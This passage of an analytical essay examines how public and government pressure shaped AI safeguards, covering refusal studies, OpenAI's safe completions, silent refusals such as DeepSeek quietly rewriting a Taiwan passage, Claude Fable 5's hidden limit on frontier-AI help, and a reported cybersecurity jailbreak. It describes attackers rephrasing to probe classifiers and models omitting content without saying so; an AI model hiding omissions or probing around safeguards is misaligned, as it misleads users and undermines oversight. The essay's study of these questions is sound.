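Alberto gives a sceptic's estimate of how much a boycott could cost OpenAI. QuitGPT's 2.5 million supporters were about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. He calculates that if 10 million users left, and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. That is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion it hoped to earn in 2026.

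People angry enough to join a boycott may be more likely than average to pay for the product. But even if all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or 2% of its target, which a company growing that quickly could absorb.

OpenAI changed the contract within three days. Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He offered the new surveillance terms on the Monday when one-star reviews passed 5,000. This fits King's finding that boycotts work mainly through bad publicity and only a little through lost sales.

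The Decoder reported that OpenAI's employees had also publicly questioned the deal, and that Altman's post about the new terms was originally a message to staff. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance, according to TechRadar. He added that the public shouldn't have to rely on trusting AI labs or intelligence agencies. Critics had found a specific gap in the text that OpenAI could fix, and without them the same number of uninstalls might have produced only an apology.

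OpenAI also probably gave up little by making the concession (a small *g* in the earlier formula). By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. The weapons clause stayed as it was. The episode is therefore poor evidence that customers could make a lab give up something it badly wanted.

Anthropic's refusal cost it more, because it lost the Pentagon's business and, on 4 March, received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon, that most customers were unaffected, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. To replace a $200 million contract, the company would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. It may have found them, since its paid subscriptions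 more than doubled between the start of 2026 and early March, according to Alberto, but it couldn't have known this would happen when it refused.

Claude's downloads rose even though Anthropic revised its own Responsible Scaling Policy in the same week. Most of the new users were presumably reacting to Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon, and few probably compared the two companies' safeguards.

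## Whether users can tell a refusal from a protection

A user whose request is refused has seen a safeguard at work, unlike most of the people who moved to Claude in March. But she doesn't know what the model would otherwise have written, or whether it would have hurt anyone. The suspicious view of public pressure depends on people being unable to tell a refusal that prevents harm from one that doesn't.

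### Five answers to one question

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the US each put two questions to each of four chatbots. The questions sounded harmless, but the researchers gave participants a harmless or malicious motive to imagine for each one. For "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?", the motive was either to help a relative who had lost family photos and messages or to expose private conversations on someone else's phone.

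Each participant had one harmless and one malicious motive for each chatbot. For half the participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests in full and held something back from the malicious ones. The other half got the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, using five strategies, and participants rated each reply on seven-point scales. This produced 3,840 ratings on each scale, half of them for full answers.

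The table shows how much lower people rated each of the other four strategies than a full answer. The example replies are invented to fit the researchers' definitions.

| Strategy | Example reply | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Seemed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | I can't help with that. | −3.45 | −2.63 | −4.18 |
| Explained refusal | I can't help with that, because the messages might belong to someone else. | −2.68 | −1.10 | −3.39 |
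| Redirection | I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can show you how to back up a phone. | −2.74 | −1.77 | −3.13 |
| Partial compliance | Recovery is sometimes possible, depending on the phone, its backups and how much time has passed. | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.34 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction 59% less than a flat refusal did, and it did less than half as much damage on every other measure of how people felt, including frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. This may be because people mostly thought the chatbot had done what they asked, as the last column shows. By definition, these replies were deliberately vague and never mentioned refusing anything, and Zheng and colleagues write of "an illusion of compliance". Yet participants found them more transparent than flat refusals and about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, perhaps because people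 who didn't notice anything missing had no reason to suspect the chatbot of hiding it.

This complicates the suspicious view, because the chatbot's users preferred the safeguard they were least likely to notice, even though onlookers may reward safeguards they can see. A lab that wants to please both groups has a reason to publicize its safeguards while hiding them in conversations.

### Did the motive matter?

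The imagined motive made little difference on average. The chatbot's strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, and the motive explained 0.04%.

The average doesn't show how ratings varied with the motive. In a regression by Zheng and colleagues that let the effect of each strategy depend on the motive, people rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the motive was malicious, so they could apparently tell who deserved to be refused. That estimate includes a separate penalty for replies that don't suit the motive, which applies to every refusal of a harmless request. Zheng and colleagues concluded instead that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but their conclusion leaves out this penalty. Even when the motive was malicious, however, people rated a full answer about 1.7 points more appropriate than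 a flat refusal.

The participants may have been right, because none of the refusals protected anybody. One of the questions was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers had screened all the replies for harmful content.

### Caution gets no credit

Users who can't judge a single refusal might still judge the system, perhaps inferring that a chatbot that sometimes declines to answer is more careful about the answers it does give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 599 people, who each rated 18 replies to factual questions. Some replies were true, some were false, and in most groups two or four were refusals. These refusals were about missing knowledge, not danger, so they are only a rough guide to safety refusals.

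Participants rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, but found the false answers more satisfying than refusals. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, adding a reason made no clear difference. Participants didn't rate the other answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused.

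Refusals did not seem to increase participants' trust in this experiment, where they were no sign of a more accurate system. Half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the system refused some questions, so participants who ignored the refusals when judging its accuracy were correct. A fairer test would use a system that mostly refuses when it would otherwise have been wrong.

### Votes, exits and second attempts

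On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to find the refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. (Ordinary answers win less than half the time presumably because voters can declare a tie.) But these voters saw the refusal next to another model's reply, which often answered the question, whereas most people who use a chatbot see only one reply.

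The requests that models refuse also differ from the ones they answer. To account for this, Kireyev used the randomness in how models write, which means the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Using public logs of conversations with 15 models, he compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. In the other six, he found no clear effect. People who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway, and adjusting for this changed the results a lot for some models. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the refusal itself accounted for only about 3 of those points, and even that could have been chance. So raw figures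 on who leaves after a refusal, which a lab can easily produce from its own logs, may greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. The study's data come from research sites popular with enthusiasts, and the models are old, so these numbers may not apply to ChatGPT today.

Users who keep chatting after a refusal haven't necessarily accepted it. In a group using GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or escalated it. About 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5% after the model had complied. This weakens the argument that refusals work by making people give up, at least for persistent users with risky requests. That explanation may still be true of people who leave, but the logs don't show whether they lost interest or asked another chatbot.

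### Refusals that blame the user

A refusal that explains the danger could help users recognise it as a protection. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models to study the reasons models give for refusing. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the 3,200 responses, after checking it against human labels on 100 examples. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% claimed the model was unable to help.

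Newer models also apologise less. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 4% or less of refusals by those from early 2026. Li and colleagues worry that refusals now sound morally superior, and they cite Zappavigna (2026) on how moralising refusals present the user's request as improper. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals judged the request negatively. Li and colleagues didn't test how users respond to this, but a distressed person might well feel judged rather than protected.

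Users may not be the main audience for this style. Labs often use AI graders to train and evaluate their models, and *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than people do, with no such gap for refusals on technical grounds. Zheng and colleagues tested six AI graders and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, although users liked it best. Some changes that look like responses to public pressure could therefore result from how AI graders score refusals.

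### Safe completions

OpenAI has since trained its models to do something close to partial compliance. Its older models learned to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI staff, shows how easily a change of wording could defeat this approach. One request asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. The o3 model worked out the numbers when the request read like an engineering problem but refused when it began with "Tell me how to light", although both versions asked for the same information.

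For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the answer instead of the request. During training, one grader scores how safe a reply is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), each from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer gets *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets a reward of 0.1, and a general answer without the dangerous details, with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, gets 0.6. The model therefore learns to say as much as the rules allow, and OpenAI calls the resulting answer a safe completion.

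OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An AI grader judged GPT-5's replies safe more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on malicious ones, where it scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

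Human reviewers mostly agreed with the graders. They judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

The closest available measure of harm came from 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. An AI grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as having moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. These ratings are estimates made for OpenAI, which built both models, and nobody tracked what users did with the answers. Still, they suggest that OpenAI moved to a less visible safeguard that worked better, contrary to what the suspicious view would predict. Users' dislike of refusals may have helped improve safety.

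Safe completions are harder to see because the model can leave something out without mentioning it. It can also disclose the omission, as in the firework example, where GPT-5 said it wouldn't give the figures, then offered a circuit template with the numbers left blank. The helpfulness grader rewards clear refusals and useful alternatives, but a reply can score just as well by answering in general terms, and the formula doesn't penalize it for failing to mention what is missing. Under OpenAI's revised policy, for example, a model may describe car thieves' methods only in broad outline, and a reader could easily take that outline for everything the model knew.

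Silence is probably most common with borderline requests. When Li and colleagues used clearly harmful ones, 90% of the refusals were explicit.

### What AI Watchman misses

Dai and colleagues, who built the AI Watchman tool for tracking refusals, call unannounced omissions "non-explicit refusals" and consider them deceptive. A model might offer a "neutral" summary in place of the text they had asked it to repeat, or agree to repeat everything and stop partway through. When they gave DeepSeek an encyclopaedia passage about Taiwan, it wrote instead that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China", with no sign that it had changed the text. They noticed because they had supplied the original, but someone who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan has nothing to compare the answer with.

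The researchers' published refusal rates leave out silent refusals. Finding them meant reading hundreds of replies by hand, so the researchers left that step out of their regular monitoring. The fall from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 therefore covers only open refusals, and GPT-5 may be refusing silently in some cases where GPT-4.1 refused openly.

Most of the fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may not be about sensitive topics. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, while GPT-5 did so in only 5.2%. Without those refusals, the refusal rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. But length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs because it was too long, yet it repeated a longer text in over 380 other cases.

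The unannounced changes are better supported, though the evidence comes from few articles. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, while GPT-5's did not rise. Each topic had about ten articles, so this was about four more refusals. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0 to 20% because of two articles.

To check whether chance could explain the abortion results, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the main article on abortion another 100 times. The model refused openly 88 times and silently the other 12. It also refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that article in the regular run. A single attempt every two weeks can therefore miss a refusal that happens most of the time. Repeating every request 100 times would be more reliable, but would raise the cost of weekly monitoring from at least $11,000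 a year to more than $1 million.

AI Watchman also connects to the models through the developer interface, and ordinary users may get different treatment. *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the ChatGPT website moderated replies more often than the developer interface did. The estimates ranged from 1.4 times as often when GPT-4o judged the replies to 15.6 times when Claude did.

People say they want to know when a company intervenes. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), 84% of respondents supported warnings on misleading search results, and 64% supported making such results less prominent. For offensive results, 85% supported warnings, but opinion on removing the results was almost evenly split. This support for warnings seems to conflict with the popularity of partial compliance. The difference between search results and chatbot answers may be one reason. People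 may also want to be told in principle, as the objections to Fable 5's silent limit suggest, but be happier in the moment when nobody tells them.

### An experiment with real losses

Most of these studies measure satisfaction, votes, or whether someone keeps typing. OpenAI's graders estimated the harm an answer could do, but no study measured the harm a safeguard prevented. None let participants find out whether a safeguard had worked, so the results can't show whether people would value an effective safeguard if they could recognise one.

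Researchers could test this with a game in which the harm is real but small. Each participant gets a secret code and a $5 bonus. A chatbot holds the code and helps everyone with ordinary tasks, while other players try to trick it into revealing codes. A participant whose code leaks loses the $5. The researchers would build four chatbots:

| | Leaks 1 code in 10 attacks | Leaks 6 codes in 10 attacks |
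|---|---|---|
| **Says when it is withholding something** | A | B |
| **Gives a vague answer and doesn't say so** | C | D |

All four would hold back equally often on harmless requests, so nobody could prefer one just because it got in the way less. Participants would try B and C, then choose one to guard their own code and one to guard a stranger's. Half would see the leak rates before choosing, and the rest would choose from experience alone. The game would pay out according to their choices.

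If most uninformed people chose B and most informed people chose C, that would mean people want protection but cannot recognise it. Publishing good test results should then raise the reward for hidden work, *q* in the multitask model. If informed people still chose B, they might value openness for its own sake or distrust the figures. Asking a separate group to choose between A and C, which leak equally often, would show how much that group values openness alone.

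Participants' choices for a stranger matter because AI safeguards often protect people other than the user. Participants might choose the better protection for their own code but the more pleasant chatbot for everyone else's. The researchers would need about 390 people in each half of the main experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share choosing C.

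## What happened when Claude Fable 5's safeguards were hidden, then shown, then widened

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that users couldn't see. Within about two days, it made the safeguard visible and warned that this would mean blocking more harmless requests. On 12 June the US government forced the model offline over a reported bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier, which also blocked more harmless requests.

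The two changes are rather different, though the suspicious view of public pressure seems to predict both. Each time, a lab under pressure gave up some precision for a safeguard that its critics could see.

### A limit that users wouldn't notice

One paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted the passage on launch day. Unlike the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, this limit applied without notifying users or providing a fallback, so Fable 5 would still answer, but less well.

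Anthropic listed three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights. With any of these methods, the user would get a fluent answer that looked much like any other.

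Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It gave safety as the reason, saying it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore them.

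### Secrecy, favouritism and the limit itself

The backlash began within hours, and some of the critics were safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. The critics were angry about several things, and Anthropic fixed only one of them.

The secrecy bothered people whom the limit would probably never affect. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained part of its search system himself. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about that system, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden rule had taken effect. Anthropic had given examples of frontier work but no clear boundary, and ordinary start-ups now use techniques that only AI labs used five years ago. A limit on 0.03% of traffic could therefore make customers doubt a much larger share of their answers.

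Other critics accused Anthropic of favouring itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy helped the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Howard wanted the lab with the best model to stop using it for frontier work and let everyone else use it instead, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

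Showing users a notice doesn't address this complaint. Anthropic's safety argument has some merit, because a rival with weaker safeguards could do more damage if it caught up sooner. But a company that only wanted to hold back competitors would have adopted the same policy, and a company worried mainly about the pace of AI could also have limited its own use of the model.

Some people thought the restriction was wrong whether or not it was visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, accused the company of refusing to help people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He seems to have exaggerated the limit's reach, since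 Anthropic said it would not affect the vast majority of AI research. His broader argument, that keeping the best research tools in a few hands slows science, doesn't depend on how many requests the limit affects.

Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the safeguards but made no other concession. By 10 June, a day after the launch, it was telling reporters that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and that users would see when this happened. Developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised.

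The restriction stayed, and Anthropic added a reason for it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies were ahead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguard would keep adversaries from using Claude to catch up. This reason is more consistent with Anthropic's exemption from the limit than the earlier worry about the overall pace of AI was. The addition also suggests that Howard and Ball had found a weakness in the original explanation.

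### Why showing a safeguard makes it wider

Anthropic's developer account said on X that the company had hidden the limit because visible safeguards "can be probed", while invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly".

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for forbidden help and sees a notice. They know that wording failed, so they change it and try again. After enough attempts, they have a fair idea of what the classifier blocks and can phrase the request to avoid it. To stop them, the lab has to block those phrasings too, and many harmless requests look similar. With a silent limit, the same person gets an answer every time and may not realise that it is worse than it should be, so the lab can target only the requests it is most sure about.

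Secrecy works best against amateurs. Engineers at a rival lab can run the code Fable 5 writes, compare it with another model's and notice that something is wrong, and the system card had just given them a reason to check. So the secrecy probably gave less protection against serious competitors than the argument implies, although it would have slowed them down.

Anthropic replaced a narrow hidden safeguard with a visible one that blocks more harmless requests and is easier to study, which is the trade the suspicious view predicts. But the critics wanted to know when a product they paid for was deliberately giving them a worse answer, not to see a show of safety. They were entitled to know, even if the safeguard became less accurate, because a notice lets users rephrase the request, go elsewhere or appeal, while without one they may spend a week building on a weakened answer.

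Secrecy also does harm that a false-positive rate doesn't measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users would start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. He would accept a visible limit on ten times as many requests to avoid that. In his made-up example, a visible limit might affect 0.3% of queries, while a hidden one might leave people worrying about 3%. Many people on X were already suspicious and insisted that the true rate must be well above 0.03%. Anthropic had also annoyed developers earlier in the year by changing Claude Code, its programming tool, without telling them.

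In the refusal experiments, people liked vague answers that they didn't recognise as refusals. Fable 5's users had been warned, which probably explains much of why they reacted differently.

Anthropic didn't estimate in its statement how many more harmless requests the visible version would block, so it is hard to tell how much less accurate the change made the safeguard. Anthropic also promised in the statement to make its biology and cybersecurity classifiers trigger less often on harmless requests, in response to the same pressure that had led it to widen this safeguard.

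### The safety margin

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers had been visible from the start. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the export controls ended, explains how the company had deliberately made them wide.

1. Imagine every request arranged in a line from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. At the dangerous end are requests to build a chain of software exploits. In the middle are ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do.
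2. Anthropic wants the classifier to block the dangerous requests and the ambiguous ones.
3. Classifiers make mistakes, and some people disguise their requests. If the classifier blocked only from the start of the ambiguous region, a dangerous request that looked more innocent than it was could slip past.
4. Anthropic therefore starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably harmless. The extra strip of blocked requests is the safety margin.
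5. For Fable 5, it made this strip much wider than for any earlier model. More disguised requests fall inside it, and so do more innocent ones.

The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if the request it gets past the classifier falls in the margin or, sometimes, among the ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, which makes it less serious than a universal one. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to 30 June was minor.

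A wide margin can hurt a lab's reputation. The more harmless requests a lab blocks, the more opportunities people have to "bypass" its safeguards without getting anything dangerous. Such a bypass can look much like a dangerous one to a reporter or an official.

### The cost of a wide classifier

In a hypothetical example, a model gets a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The lab can use a narrow classifier, which catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, or a wide one, which catches 99% and wrongly blocks 2%.

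| | Narrow classifier | Wide classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are dangerous | 8.3% | 0.5% |

Nearly everyone who sees a notice from the wide classifier has done nothing wrong. The classifier stops nine more dangerous requests and blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,100 for each extra dangerous request.

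The wide classifier could still be the better choice. If each needless block costs a user 50 cents' worth of time, stopping one more dangerous request costs about $1,055. If one in every thousand missed requests led to a cyberattack that did $10 million of damage, each miss would cost $10,000 on average, far more than stopping it. But if the attacker could get the same help from a weaker model with no such classifier, blocking the request would prevent almost no damage, too little to justify the 19,000 interruptions.

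The table is also based on one attempt per person, but an attacker who sees a notice can try again. If each attempt has a separate 10% chance of beating the narrow classifier, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Against the wide classifier, where each attempt has a 1% chance, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, which is about the same as for a single attempt against the narrow one. In these terms, Anthropic's original case for secrecy was that if hiding the narrow classifier led attackers to stop after one try, it would protect people about as well as a visible wide one, without the additional 19,000 blocks.

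Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from each failure, which raises their chances of success. But the lab may also notice a run of blocked requests and close the account before the tenth try.

### The order of 12 June

The next dispute began on 11 June, the date of Anthropic's revised system card. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Then Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

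Those details come from people familiar with Amazon. Publicly, an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon may not have been the only company to complain. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five others called senior officials that Thursday night and Friday morning.

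Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat it wouldn't describe. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government acted "reluctantly" after Dario Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters. Someone familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Both accounts could be mostly right, since officials may have spent hours on the phone without giving Anthropic any technical detail.

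Official statements don't settle what prompted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no reasons beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

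Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, published on the day the company got its products back. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the department needed an emergency order.

The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not find out why, and Anthropic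 said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Some saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute, though Sacks denied this. The jailbreak may have been only the last of several grievances, so fixing it may not have been what ended the controls.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass hadn't unlocked any capability unique to Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight other models could write the exploit, and all of them could, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

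Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. She also signed an open letter that asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls and argued that defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

All this is good evidence that the information in the report wasn't dangerous, but weaker evidence about the safeguard. An official told Axios that other models weren't comparable national security threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos, the model underneath Fable 5. On that view, what the researchers extracted matters less than what someone else might extract the same way. Anthropic replied that the technique reached only low-risk material at the edge of what its classifiers block and exposed none of Mythos's unusual abilities.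 An independent tester could check this by trying the technique on seriously harmful tasks and publishing how often it worked, but not the technique itself.

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this information. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

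### The classifier that ended the ban

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, government officials insisted during the negotiations on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8.

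Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Programming is one of the main things people pay Anthropic for, so even a small increase would interrupt a lot of work. If 400,000 out of a million requests were about routine coding, flagging an extra 1% of them would interrupt 4,000 more requests.

The 99% figure also measures only how well the classifier stops a technique that Anthropic already knew about and trained it to stop. The next person to attack Fable 5 will probably use a different one.

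If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right, this change supports the suspicious view much better than the hidden limit did. Pressure produced a safeguard that hinders more programmers and blocks work that attackers could do with other models anyway. In the invented example, Anthropic accepted thousands more blocked requests and stopped hardly any additional harm. In return, it got a fix that it could build in under three weeks and that officials could check. Users had no right to this change comparable to their right to know about the silent limit.

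The deal covered more than the classifier. Lutnick's letter recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, offered computing power for joint research, and said it was setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

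Most users will never see that work, and some of it may prevent more harm than the classifier does. In terms of the earlier model, the government raised the reward for hidden effort as well as for visible effort. The two kinds of effort may still compete for staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved people from various teams to double the number working on cybersecurity safeguards. It didn't say what those people had been doing.

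We can't learn much from this case about how labs respond to ordinary criticism. The government could shut off Anthropic's best product while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few labs in that position would refuse to add a new classifier. Anthropic's users, who had no such power, had been complaining that the safeguards were too broad. OpenAI also gave way to the government that month, limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman wrote that he didn't think the process was "optimal".

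### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government spent much of June arguing about whether the bypass was serious, with no agreed way to measure that. Afterwards Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much further the jailbreak takes someone than the tools they could already get, including weaker AI models.
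- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic released an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. The levels run from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

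The capability gain criterion would have mattered most in June, because it depends on whether weaker models can do the same thing. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score near zero on capability gain and low on breadth. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic officials called the jailbreak relatively simple.

The overall rating therefore depends heavily on how the scores combine. A hypothetical jailbreak might score 0 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 4 for ease and 3 for discoverability, each out of 4. The average is 2, which sounds moderately serious, but a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new isn't dangerous, however easy it is to use. Multiplying the scores would give 0, which seems closer to the truth here. But multiplying would also give a devastating technique a score close to 0 if it were almost impossible to find. The score would rise only after somebody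 posted the technique online.

It also matters who does the scoring, because a lab has an interest in finding that jailbreaks of its own models are minor. In June, the government didn't accept Anthropic's word for it. The scale would be more convincing if outside testers could apply it to the same evidence and publish their scores.

Anthropic has a new programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other labs whose models have the same weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls this much more transparent than usual, since most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. But Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports, and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks that could help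 someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

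## Whether the press reports policy changes accurately

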